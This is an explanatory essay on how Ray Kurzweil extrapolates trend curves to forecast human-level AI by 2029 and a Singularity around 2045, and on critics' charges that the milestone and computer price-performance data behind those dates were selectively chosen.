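# Kurzweil's Singularity Forecasts: How They Are Extrapolated from Trends, and the Charge That the Data Were Selected

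## What Kurzweil forecast and how the forecast is built

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who worked on early machines for reading text, recognising speech and synthesising music, and who later joined Google. Outside engineering, he is best known for predicting that a computer will match human intelligence by 2029, and that around 2045 technological change will become so fast that it breaks the continuity of human history. He calls that later period the Singularity. He arrives at these dates by fitting curves to the record of past technology and extending them into the future. Critics continue to charge that he selected the data to fit his curves.

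Kurzweil first became interested in trends for commercial reasons. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and seldom because engineers cannot make them work. He began to model how fast electronic components were improving so that he could design products for the parts that would be on sale when the work was done. His forecasts apply the same method over decades instead of years.

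### The two dates

Kurzweil forecasts human-level machine intelligence for 2029, and he takes passing a "valid" Turing test as the mark of it. In this test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges question a machine and some humans by text, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. Turing left the procedure open, so Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who have a bet on the outcome, wrote their own rules. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes these rules as much harder than other versions. He adds that a machine able to pass would have to hide some of its strengths, since an instant answer to any mathematical problem would give it away. On his account, the machine of 2029 would therefore already be far beyond the best humans in most fields.

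Nothing comparable exists for 2045. In 2005 Kurzweil defined the Singularity by a pace of change rapid enough to transform human life irreversibly. In 2024 he emphasized a merger in which people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and expand their intelligence many millions of times. He expects the two to come together, but one could happen without the other. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found it unclear why a particular disruptive event should fall in the 2040s, given that he already expects enormous computing power in the early 2030s.

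Kurzweil introduced his dates gradually. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He traces the year 2029 to *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an essay that sets out most of the later argument, lists four "prominent dates", all for computing power. He expected $1,000 to buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the whole human race around 2049, and one cent to buy the same capacities around 2037 and 2059, respectively. The list does not include 2045, which appears in *The Singularity Is Near* alongside a forecast that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In 2024 he repeated the 2029 and 2045 dates and judged that events had kept to schedule.

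### Older meanings of "singularity"

Kurzweil took the word "singularity" from others. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined, such as x = 0 for 1/x. In the 1950s John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, spoke of accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), traces the usage to conversations between von Neumann and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them in designing machines, so it could design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the term "technological singularity" from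 1983 on, and by 1993 he had named greater-than-human intelligence as its main cause.

Good argued about what would follow if an ultraintelligent machine existed, and his argument depends on no trend data and gives no date. On Kurzweil's account, the acceleration has been under way since the first cells, and machines that design machines keep it going once the pace exceeds what human engineers can manage. The two arguments are therefore open to different attacks. A critic who shows that Kurzweil's curves rest on badly chosen data undermines his dates but not Good's reasoning. If self-improving machines turned out to gain little from each round of redesign, Good's explosion would stall, and so might the Singularity of 2045, but Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 could still come true, since it concerns only the arrival of a human-level machine.

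### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls the acceleration the law of accelerating returns. In the 2001 essay he argues that an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the methods of one stage to create the next. Its rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, and so do its "returns", such as speed or cost-effectiveness. As computing becomes cheaper, he adds, people spend more on improving it, and the exponential rate itself begins to climb. Any technical approach, which he calls a paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential, but a new paradigm then takes over and the growth continues.

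In a shorter version for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he illustrated the feedback with an example from computing. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas computers now work out many details of their successors. Such feedback does not guarantee exponential growth, because the remaining problems may get harder as the tools get better. Growth is exponential only if each gain is proportional to the level already reached, which has to be checked against the data. The forecasts depend more on the claim about successive paradigms. Kurzweil expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, so all his forecasts for later years depend on a successor.

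Kurzweil has changed how he states the law of accelerating returns. In 2001 and 2005 the law covers every evolutionary process since life began. In the introduction to the 2024 book he states it for information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. The accompanying chart, which begins in 1939, shows what he calls a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. In 2001 he had stressed that his line, drawn over the whole twentieth century, bent upwards. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical treatment, presents him as claiming that the law makes the Singularity inevitable and not merely likely, which even a well-fitted curve cannot establish.

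### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by a constant factor in each unit of time. Starting from 1, a quantity that doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, while one that gains 1 every year reaches 11. On an ordinary chart, the doubling quantity seems to stay flat and then rise sharply, so analysts usually plot it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. On this axis, steady doubling appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

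In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. It grows to 2, then 8, 128 and 32,768, and its graph curves upwards even on a logarithmic axis. Kurzweil reported this pattern for computing in 2001. By his count, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year at the time he wrote.

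A double exponential has a finite value at every date, however steep it gets, but hyperbolic growth becomes infinite at a finite date. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the quantity has no finite value at the end of the second year. That is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and Kurzweil does not forecast one. He wrote in 2001 and again in 2005 that growth rates would remain finite, and in 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor. His 2005 illustration of it was misleading, because it plotted 1/x, a hyperbolic curve of the kind he does not forecast.

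An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. A quantity that starts at 1, initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year and has a ceiling of 1,000 reaches about 31 after five years, 506 after ten and 970 after fifteen. Without the ceiling, it would reach 32, 1,024 and 32,768. The two curves differ by only 3 percent after five years, which is less than the error in most historical data, so one cannot tell from early figures whether a ceiling lies ahead. Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve. He claims that a series of them, each rising as the one before it flattens, adds up to a continuing exponential, and that the physical limits of computation will not stop it in this century.

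### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil thinks most forecasters wrongly expect change to continue at the pace of the last few years, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. He calls this the "intuitive linear" view and contrasts it with the "historical exponential" view, which assumes that the pace of change will keep increasing. One of his examples is the plan made in 1990 to transcribe the human genome within fifteen years. Some biochemists doubted it because they had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, but the project finished slightly early. The example is fair, though he chose it knowing the outcome. He acknowledges that people can also expect too much growth, and cites the investors of the late 1990s who priced internet companies for faster growth than any reasonable exponential would deliver.

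His best-known number comes from the exponential view. He wrote in 2001 and 2005 that the twenty-first century will produce about 20,000 years of progress, not 100, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The figure assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same method gives his remark that the next century's worth of progress will take only 25 calendar years (20 + 40 + half of 80). Continuous compounding lowers the total to about 14,800, which would make little difference to his argument, but the total depends much more on the doubling time. If the rate doubled every twenty years, the same sum would come to about 1,200.

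There is also no direct way to measure a year of progress. Kurzweil equates the rate of progress with the rate of paradigm shifts, so his figure of 20,000 years depends on what he counts as a paradigm shift and what date he assigns to each one.

Some criticism of the number is mistaken. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* continues the halving and finds that after the fifteenth round, some 27 years on, all the technological change of the twentieth century would fit into about eight hours. That would be absurd, but endless halving is hyperbolic growth, which a rate of progress that doubles every decade does not produce. At that rate, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take roughly 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 calendar years. The blocks keep getting shorter,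 but by less each time. The mistake is easy to make because Kurzweil's rounded figures, fourteen and seven, look like the start of repeated halving.

### From a series to a date

The forecast itself has six steps. Here they are with the choices that Kurzweil made in 2001:

1. Pick a series. His main one is price-performance, the calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys in constant dollars, and he plotted it for 49 machines.
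2. Fit a curve to it. He used a double exponential.
3. Extend the curve past the last data point, in this case by more than half a century.
4. Set a threshold. He estimated the capacity of the human brain at 2 × 10^16 cps.
5. Infer intelligence from computing power. He concedes that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and expects the study of the brain to provide much of the software.
6. Read off the date at which the curve crosses the threshold, which for one brain at $1,000 is about 2023.

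In 2005 Kurzweil expected devices the size of a personal computer to have enough hardware by about 2020, software models of human intelligence to be ready by the mid-2020s, and a machine to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. His 2029 date therefore allows roughly nine years between adequate hardware and a machine that passes the test. As AI Impacts pointed out, he argues that software will develop fast but does not measure its progress in years or compare it with that of hardware, so the nine-year allowance is closer to a judgement than to a figure read from a chart. For 2045 he extends the same computing curve to a higher threshold, where the hardware built in a single year has a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

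### Where selection can enter

Data selection means choosing data in a way that helps produce the result. It need not be dishonest, because anyone who looks for turning points and knows the recent past better than the remote past will favor recent events without noticing.

The most visible choice of data is in Kurzweil's chart Countdown to Singularity, which plots a set of milestones to show that acceleration goes back to the origin of life. Kurzweil had to decide what counts as a milestone. He says this decision doesn't matter, because other people's lists give the same line. Bias in the choice would damage the general form of the law of accelerating returns, but it wouldn't affect the arithmetic behind 2029, which uses only data on computers.

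The choice of machines directly affects the forecast dates. Leaving out a good early computer or a poor late one makes the trend line steeper, so it reaches every threshold sooner. In 2001 Kurzweil described his 49 machines as "famous", while the 2024 chart shows the best price-performance achieved. A machine can easily meet one of these criteria and not the other.

Selection can also occur in the choice of which technologies to chart. Besides computing, Kurzweil charts memory, DNA sequencing, communications, internet hosts and the shrinking size of devices, and reports exponential growth in all of them. We can't estimate what share of technologies grow exponentially from a collection of ones that did. That would require a sample chosen without regard to growth rate.

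The starting date also affects which curve fits best. A series can curve if it begins with the calculators of the 1890 census but be straight if it begins in 1939. Kurzweil says he starts later because programmable computers are easier to compare with one another, and he adds that approximate figures extend the trend back to the 1880s. His reason is decent, but the choice still matters because small differences in curvature lead to large differences in the forecast over forty years of extrapolation.

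Selection can enter one last time after the forecasts are made, when someone decides which ones to score. According to Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*, Kurzweil claims 86 percent accuracy for 147 predictions since the 1990s. He scored them himself, and the percentage depends on which statements were included, how loosely he read them, and how much credit he gave late or partial successes.

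## How the milestones in the Countdown to Singularity chart were chosen

Kurzweil's Countdown to Singularity chart has 22 labels for milestones spanning roughly four billion years. Someone else would have chosen a different 22, and most of the argument about the chart is over whether a different selection would produce the same line.

### How the chart is drawn

Kurzweil plots each event by its age and the time until the next event. The chart is log-log, so each step along either axis is a factor of ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. Life, at the top left, began about four billion years ago, two billion years before the first complex cells. Agriculture, some 10,000 years old, came several thousand years before writing and the wheel. The telephone, electricity and radio share one point about a century ago, a few decades before the computer. The personal computer, at the bottom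 right, preceded the World Wide Web by fourteen years.

Some of that pattern is unavoidable. Every event on the chart has a successor that has already happened, so the gap after an event can never be longer than the event's age. All the points must therefore lie below the diagonal where gap equals age, but they need not form a sloping line. If major events had come at a steady rate of one every hundred million years, the gaps would all be the same and the points would form a horizontal line. Kurzweil's gaps instead shrink roughly in proportion to age, each being very roughly half the event's age. That regularity could come either from history or from the habits of people who write lists of major events.

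### The lists behind the line

Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of key events on the same axes to back his claim that the choice of events does not matter. The sources include the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History, and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". Authors disagree about dates and choose events by different criteria, so the line thickens into a band, but it slopes the same way.

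Most of these lists came from the collection of Theodore Modis, a Swiss physicist and forecaster. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) explains that he started with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics told him that the choice could be biased. So he searched the internet for phrases like "Major Events in the History of" and kept the timelines that struck him as complete and credible. Sagan's calendar gave him 47 events, the museum 20 and the encyclopaedia 16. Other lists came from a 1991 Los Angeles symposium on the history of life and from an article by two physicists on the early universe. The biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent a list without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. The thirteenth list was Modis's own.

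Modis included it partly because he needed events from the twentieth century, which the other authors had neglected. Only Sagan's list reached that far, and Modis distrusted its form. The recent end of the series, which matters most to anyone asking whether change is still speeding up, therefore depends almost entirely on one man's judgement. Modis had only one entry for each milestone in the last hundred years, so he could not calculate an error from the spread between authors. He arbitrarily assigned the average error from the rest of the data instead.

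To turn the 302 dates into one series, Modis then sorted them into time buckets that grow longer, in logarithmic steps, the further back they go. He chose the buckets so that each contained one cluster of dates, and the peak of each cluster became a "canonical milestone". There are 28, from the big bang to the internet, and some combine many events. One includes the Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, and another includes DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War and Sputnik. Averaging also distorts some dates, placing the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs about ten million years too late.

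Modis, in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), printed the dates of the older milestones. Sorted by powers of ten, they are strikingly even:

| Years ago | Canonical milestones (main event of each cluster) | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 billion | life on Earth; complex cells; multicellular life | 3 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | Cambrian explosion; first mammals; first flowering plants | 3 |
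| 10 to 100 million | asteroid collision; first hominids; first orangutan | 3 |
| 1 to 10 million | chimpanzees and humans diverge; first stone tools | 2 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | *Homo sapiens*; domestication of fire; human DNA types diverge; modern humans | 4 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | rock art; agriculture; first cities | 3 |

Modis treats the series as a record of growing complexity but has no separate measure of complexity. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumes that all 28 are about equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore inversely proportional to the time until the next one. If the internet matters less than the Cambrian explosion, his method overstates how much complexity the internet added. He defends the assumption by arguing that the biggest events must be of comparable size,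 and he warns that his error estimates exclude this source of error.

Kurzweil reprinted the 28 milestones as a third version of his chart because he thought Modis's clustering had removed the noise from the lists. But in *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accused Kurzweil and other believers in the Singularity of practicing "para-science" by neglecting to verify data or estimate uncertainties.

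The complaint has substance. Two of Kurzweil's fifteen lists are attributed to Modis, who drew up his 2002 list after going through the other twelve, so it is not independent of them. Most of the lists also cover only part of the span. The physicists John Barrow and Joseph Silk have 23 entries spread over 20 billion years, while Phillip Tobias, who studied human fossils, has 23 entries for the last 16 million. Both lists are of ordinary length and cover their writers' own fields. When the two are plotted together, the typical gap between entries shrinks about a thousandfold from galaxies to hominids, simply because the same number of entries covers so much less time. Modis rescaled the lists so that they agreed over the periods they shared, whereas Kurzweil plotted the gaps without adjustment.

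The units of Sagan's calendar also distort the spacing of his entries. The calendar compresses 15 billion years into one year, so a day stands for 41 million years and a second for about 475. Between 570 and 210 million years ago, his entries come exactly 40 million years apart because he was filling in one per day. From 4,800 years ago, they come every 400 or 500 years because he was filling in one per second. The pace doesn't accelerate within either period, only where Sagan moves to a smaller unit. Modis noticed this distortion but still used the list.

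Better evidence for Kurzweil comes from outside this collection, in a list of turning points that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled without reference to Kurzweil's. According to *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, nearly the same simple curve describes both lists, and the curve reaches infinity around 2027 for Panov's and 2029 for Kurzweil's. This match is hard to explain by one man choosing events to suit his theory. But the two men could share a bias, and both were looking back from about the same date.

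### The charge of selection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could list Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the time, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. He also recalled that in the 1960s one could have plotted 1776, the American Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement and gay rights as an accelerating expansion of empathy that would reach a singularity around 1969.

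Lanier's examples show that a convincing run of points is easy to produce and that a trend can be real and still stop, but they do not show that Kurzweil chose badly. Lanier accepted that exponential processes exist, but he thought they were local and bounded. His example from biology was the dinosaurs, which grew bigger for a long time in something like an arms race but could not have kept growing without limit. He also objected to counting the Cambrian explosion and modern gadgets as events of one kind on the chart.

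The biologist PZ Myers attacked the biological half of the chart. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011), a blog essay, quotes him as saying that the ancestry of the cow has similar taxonomic divisions. He asked whether cows, having kept pace with primates through the first few billion years of the chart, were also on course for the Singularity.

The chart's labels support this criticism. Seven of the 22 name successively narrower groups that include humans: the class of mammals, the order of primates, the superfamily Hominoidea, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo*, the species *Homo sapiens* and the subspecies *Homo sapiens sapiens*. Each group lies inside the one before it, so it has to be younger. A zoologist could make a similar list for the cow, including the ruminants and the bovids, and would probably find shrinking intervals there too. Kurzweil could fairly answer that he is tracing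 the path that leads to technology, but that narrows his claim. Tracing our own ancestry cannot show that evolution in general accelerates, which is what the law of accelerating returns asserts.

Other critics objected to what the chart omits and how it groups events. World of Weird Things' *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* calls it absurd that the chart includes the personal computer but not spaceflight, the Moon landing or nuclear weapons. The post also complains that art is missing, though the chart does have a label for it. In Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006), Timothy Lee asked why the telephone, electricity and radio count as one event when each was arguably as revolutionary as the computer. He wrote that splitting them into three events about fifteen years apart would break the chart's straight line.

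Lee overstates the damage. On the chart, he reads a gap of about fifty years between electricity and the computer. Cutting that gap to fifteen years would lower the point by about half a power of ten, on an axis that spans nine. The points would fit the line less neatly, but the trend would remain because, as Lee himself notes, a log-log chart is "extraordinarily forgiving", and doubling or halving a value barely moves the point. His other suggestion is more damaging. He thinks major inventions may have arrived every 15 to 20 years since the Industrial Revolution. If so, the right-hand end of the chart should be flat, and it slopes down only because inventions were lumped together.

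### Extending the line to last month

The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the chart's line stops about thirty years before the book came out. He thought Kurzweil was basically right about intelligent machines, but in *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, September 2005) he called the chart a cheat. He extended the line to the previous month and found that inventions big enough to count as paradigm shifts should by then have been arriving about once a week.

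Kurzweil replied by email that extending a log-log plot is not valid, because a logarithmic time axis counts back from the present and cannot run into the future. He had drawn the chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past. To make a forecast, he wrote, one should plot the rate of paradigm shift against ordinary calendar time. He had done this in another chart, which showed how many years technologies from the telephone to the cell phone took to reach mass use.

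He is right about the future, but Drum's argument was about the past, from 1975 to 2005. If the line holds for those years, people should have seen the weekly inventions. If it doesn't, the chart gives no evidence of acceleration in the decades when Kurzweil says it was fastest. Lee thought Drum's argument was a little unfair, but he still pointed out that titling a chart "Countdown to Singularity" encourages readers to think the present is special.

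Drum would have got much the same answer in any other year. If each gap on the line is half the event's age, an event from a month ago should be followed by another about two weeks later. This is as true of a line drawn in 1805 as of one drawn in 2005, because each event's age is counted back from the date the line is drawn.

### How a list-maker can produce the line

Lee attributed the chart's straight line to the limits of what people know about the past. He could name only about a dozen events from the first thousand years of the Christian era, and he knew this was because of his own ignorance.

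Suppose that a list-maker names equally many events for each tenfold of age, say four for the period from 10,000 to 1,000 years ago, four for 1,000 to 100, and so on. If the events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each is 10^(−1/4), or about 0.56, times as old as the one before. Starting at 10,000 years ago, the ages are

10,000, 5,623, 3,162, 1,778, 1,000.

The gaps are 4,377, 2,461, 1,384 and 778 years, and each of them is 0.44 of the age of the event at which it begins. With n events per tenfold of age, the rule is

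gap = (1 − 10^(−1/n)) × age.

On a log-log chart this is a straight line that falls by one step for every step towards the present. The formula does not include the true pace of events.

If exactly one notable event happened every ten years, there would be 900 between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, 90 between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and 9 between 100 and 10 years ago. Someone who listed only four from each period would leave out 896, 86 and 5 events, respectively. The gaps between events on the resulting chart would shrink several hundredfold, even though the events happened at a constant rate.

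The points stay close to a straight line even if a list-maker is inconsistent about how many events to include for each tenfold increase in age. With two events per tenfold increase, the gap from each event to the next is 0.68 of the earlier event's age, and with eight it is 0.25. A fourfold difference in the number of events therefore shifts the line by less than half of a tenfold step on the chart's logarithmic scale. Lists by very different authors will fall in the same band as long as they all thin out the past in roughly this way. The agreement of fifteen lists is thus weaker support than Kurzweil takes it to be, because comparing lists can reveal one author's quirks but not a habit that all the authors share.

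Modis's milestones fit the pattern closely. The 18 in the table above average exactly three for each tenfold increase in age. If they were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale at that rate, Modis's measure of complexity, which is the inverse of the gap between milestones, would grow by a factor of 2.15 from one milestone to the next. In the exponential he fitted to his data, it grows by a factor of 2.13. The fit matches the spacing of the milestones, but we cannot tell from it whether that spacing comes from history or from compilers' habits and logarithmic buckets.

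History may still have accelerated. Lee thinks it obviously did, because technology changes faster than species do, and modern technology changes faster than technology did several thousand years ago. But a list-maker's habits would produce the same straight line whether or not history accelerated, so the line cannot establish that it did.

### Tests that could separate the two

Real acceleration and selective memory produce different results when the chart is drawn from another year. Lee tried this informally by imagining himself in 1906 and listing the printing press as 450 years old, the steam engine as 200, the railroad as 100, the telegraph as 70, the telephone as 30 and radio as 12. The gaps between each event and the next are 0.56, 0.50, 0.30, 0.57 and 0.60 of the earlier event's age, which gives a fairly straight line. He concluded from it that humans were due to transcend biology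 around 1945. But Lee wrote the list in 2006 to make a point, so he too chose his data knowing what result he wanted.

A proper test would use chronologies written in earlier centuries. Suppose that milestones do crowd towards 2045 and that each gap is 0.44 of the time still left. A writer in 1800, 245 years before that date, should have found the latest milestones more than a century apart. If writers at that time instead listed great events every few years as they approached their own day, the crowding came from how they chose events.

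It would be easier to take a modern list, delete everything after 1800 and recalculate the ages from there, but we would learn much less. Modis's canonical series has no milestone between the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution. Nobody writing in 1770 would have left the previous two and a half centuries blank. The shortened list would depart from the straight line near its end, and we could not tell whether little happened in those centuries or modern compilers have merged and forgotten most of what did.

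One can also fix the criterion before looking at the dates. Kurzweil defines mass adoption as use by a quarter of the population in advanced countries, and anyone can apply that definition to the telephone or the web without first deciding whether it deserves to be a milestone. The rule can't be applied to the Cambrian explosion, and somebody still has to choose which technologies to time, but it prevents anyone from combining three inventions into one milestone or leaving out an inconvenient one.

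### Huebner's count of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at the US Naval Air Warfare Center, used a far longer list than Kurzweil's or Modis's. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages from a history of science and technology by Bunch and Hellemans. He divided the number of events per year by the world's population and fitted a bell-shaped curve, adjusted for population growth. The curve peaks in 1873 and falls throughout the twentieth century. Patents issued to US residents, per head of the US population, peaked in 1916. He inferred that technology had reached about 85 percent of the limit of what is economically feasible, and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

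Huebner's rate of innovation declines because he divides by population. He says that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth, but that population grew even faster. His fitted curve gives about 16 events a year per billion people in 1873 and about 6 in 2000. Multiplying by the population at each date gives a little over 20 events a year in 1873 and about 36 in 2000. Kurzweil's law concerns the total pace of change, so a fall in innovations per person does not contradict it. Huebner's result bears on how hard the next invention is for the average person, a different and perhaps more interesting question.

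The same totals still fit poorly with the Countdown chart. If milestones become more frequent towards the present as Kurzweil's line implies, the number per year is inversely proportional to how long ago they occurred. Bunch and Hellemans's 2004 book should then list more than ten times as many events per year for the mid-1990s as for the early 1870s, but it lists less than twice as many. The book has room for thousands of entries, and it does not reproduce the pattern found in lists of twenty or thirty.

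Huebner's critics mostly attacked his list. Adler (2005) collected their replies for New Scientist in *Entering a dark age of innovation*. Kurzweil dismissed the list as "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events" that had no basis as a measure of innovation. The objection is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to a list of 22. Eric Drexler, who developed many of the founding ideas of nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computation, and noted that only some of these had grown exponentially. John Smart, of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, accepted the decline but thought that innovation had moved out of sight, into the computation behind the design and manufacture of things like cars. Huebner answered that advances that chroniclers of technology don't notice are probably minor.

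That answer defers to the chroniclers, whose counting has its own quirks. Huebner reports that Bunch and Hellemans list 37 separate events for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He takes this to mean that his figures understate the decline, since removing the repeats would lower the recent counts. The repeats also show how much the result can depend on what a compiler counts as an event.

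Patent counts are not a consistent measure either, though they look more objective. Reason (2005) points out that Huebner's patent rate, after falling by half between 1915 and 1985, had climbed back to 75 percent of its peak by 1999, and the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent law changed substantially over the period. The same article cites a 2012 finding by Woodley of a 0.865 correlation between Huebner's index and the figures in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Huebner can therefore claim, as Kurzweil does in defence of his own chart, that independent lists agree with him. Since the two men draw opposite conclusions, such agreement cannot settle the matter for either of them.

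### Modis's forecasts, twenty years on

In 2002 Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones and published the forecasts from each, which could then be tested against later events. The S-curve fitted somewhat better, and he thought it more sensible. The last milestone in his data, the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, is dated 1995. Under the exponential, the next milestone would come 13.4 years later, followed by two more at intervals of 6.3 and 3.0 years. Under the S-curve, the next would come after 38 years.

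Two decades later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis compared the forecasts with what had happened. The exponential had implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he found none. The S-curve implies one around 2033, which he thinks could be a cluster of achievements in artificial intelligence, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He takes the result as confirmation that there is no reason to expect a Singularity.

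The exponential that failed, however, is a function of the milestone's number, not of calendar time. Each gap is 0.47 times the one before, so the gaps after 1995 total about 25 years, and infinitely many milestones should have occurred by about 2020. Kurzweil forecasts finite growth rates and never claimed anything like this. Modis's test is therefore strong evidence against extending the canonical milestones as they stand, as Drum did with Kurzweil's chart, but much weaker evidence against a slower acceleration.

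Deciding that no milestone has occurred is also a judgement, and Modis made it himself, having collected the lists, written one of them and made the forecast. A defender of the exponential could propose the smartphone for 2008, gene editing for 2015 and large language models for 2018. Modis could reply that none of these compares with a milestone that includes DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy. But that milestone is so large because he merged half a dozen events with decades of hindsight, and nobody has yet done the same for the years after 2000. All but one of the authors he drew on had ignored the twentieth century, so we would expect a lack of recognised milestones in recent years on either curve.

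Modis wrote in 2012 that the exponential pattern required more milestones in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century, for which his series has three. No reasonable list has at least four events of that size for 2025, so the pattern fails here regardless of who judges the milestones.

The forecast for 2033 is much easier to satisfy. A canonical milestone's date is the average of the dates in a cluster of achievements, so whoever chooses the achievements also determines the date. If the cluster starts with the chatbots of the early 2020s and ends with an advance in nanotechnology in the 2040s, its average will be near 2033 whether or not the S-curve is right. To prevent this, Modis or a critic would have to write down now what will count, and let people who have seen neither curve compile the milestones.

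## Which computers go into the price-performance chart

Kurzweil takes his forecast dates from another chart, which shows the price-performance (calculations per second per $1,000) of 49 calculators and computers from 1900 to about 2000. It required fewer judgements than the milestones did, because a machine has a speed and a price, whereas nobody can measure the importance of the Cambrian explosion. But Kurzweil still had to decide which machines to include, what year to assign each one, and how to compare the speed of a tabulator with that of a personal computer.

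### Five technologies on one line

The machines come from five technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators, computers made of relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum-tube computers, computers made of separate transistors, and integrated circuits. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes how each gave way to the next. For example, engineers moved to transistors, which work differently, once they could shrink vacuum tubes no further without losing the vacuum. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, but Kurzweil (2002) said in *Where will technology lead us?* that plotting the machines showed him that the acceleration began before integrated circuits.

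Lanier complained that extending a Moore's law chart over a longer period blends different phenomena. The engineering does differ, but someone who needs calculations does not much care whether relays or transistors perform them, so it is reasonable to use a single measure for all five technologies.

Kurzweil concluded from the chart that price-performance doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. At those rates, it would have improved about 10,000 times between 1910 and 1950 and a further 256 times by 1966.

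### Plotting only the best machine

Kurzweil's later rule, to plot the best price-performance achieved by each date rather than the most famous machines, is well justified because he wants to know when a brain's worth of computing becomes affordable. That depends on the cheapest source of calculations. An average over everything on sale would include machines that people bought for reasons other than cheap computation.

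A famous computer can have much worse price-performance than the best one available. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer, listed at $50 million in 2002, with a 2004 Dell personal computer. The supercomputer cost about 34 times as much for the same performance. That is about five doublings, so a chart that switches from supercomputers to personal computers partway through will show some growth that comes only from the switch.

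Even consistently plotting the best machine exaggerates growth somewhat, because manufacturers sell many more models than they used to. Suppose the price-performance of the models on sale in a given year follows a bell curve on a logarithmic axis, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of three of the typical model. The best of five models would then be about 3.6 times as good as the typical one, and the best of 500 about 28 times as good. Going from five models to 500 would therefore raise the plotted value about eightfold without any technical progress. That is three doublings, a small share of the dozens on the whole chart.

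Deciding what counts as a machine is harder. Nordhaus retells the story of a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a champion abacus user and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus user took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, and the calculator operator took 120. An abacus also costs far less than an electric calculator, so by purchase price alone it would belong on a chart of the best price-performance of 1946. That seems absurd because most of the cost of using an abacus is the operator's wages, which Kurzweil's measure leaves out. This omission also affects every hand-operated calculator on the chart, but hardly affects modern computers.

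### Tuomi's objections

The most detailed criticism of the data came from Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish innovation researcher. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he argued that people use "Moore's law" for several different quantities that double at different rates. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade after 1971. The doubling time grew to about 33 months after the 80386 came out, and to about 54 months over the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Processor speed, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), took a little over three years to double.

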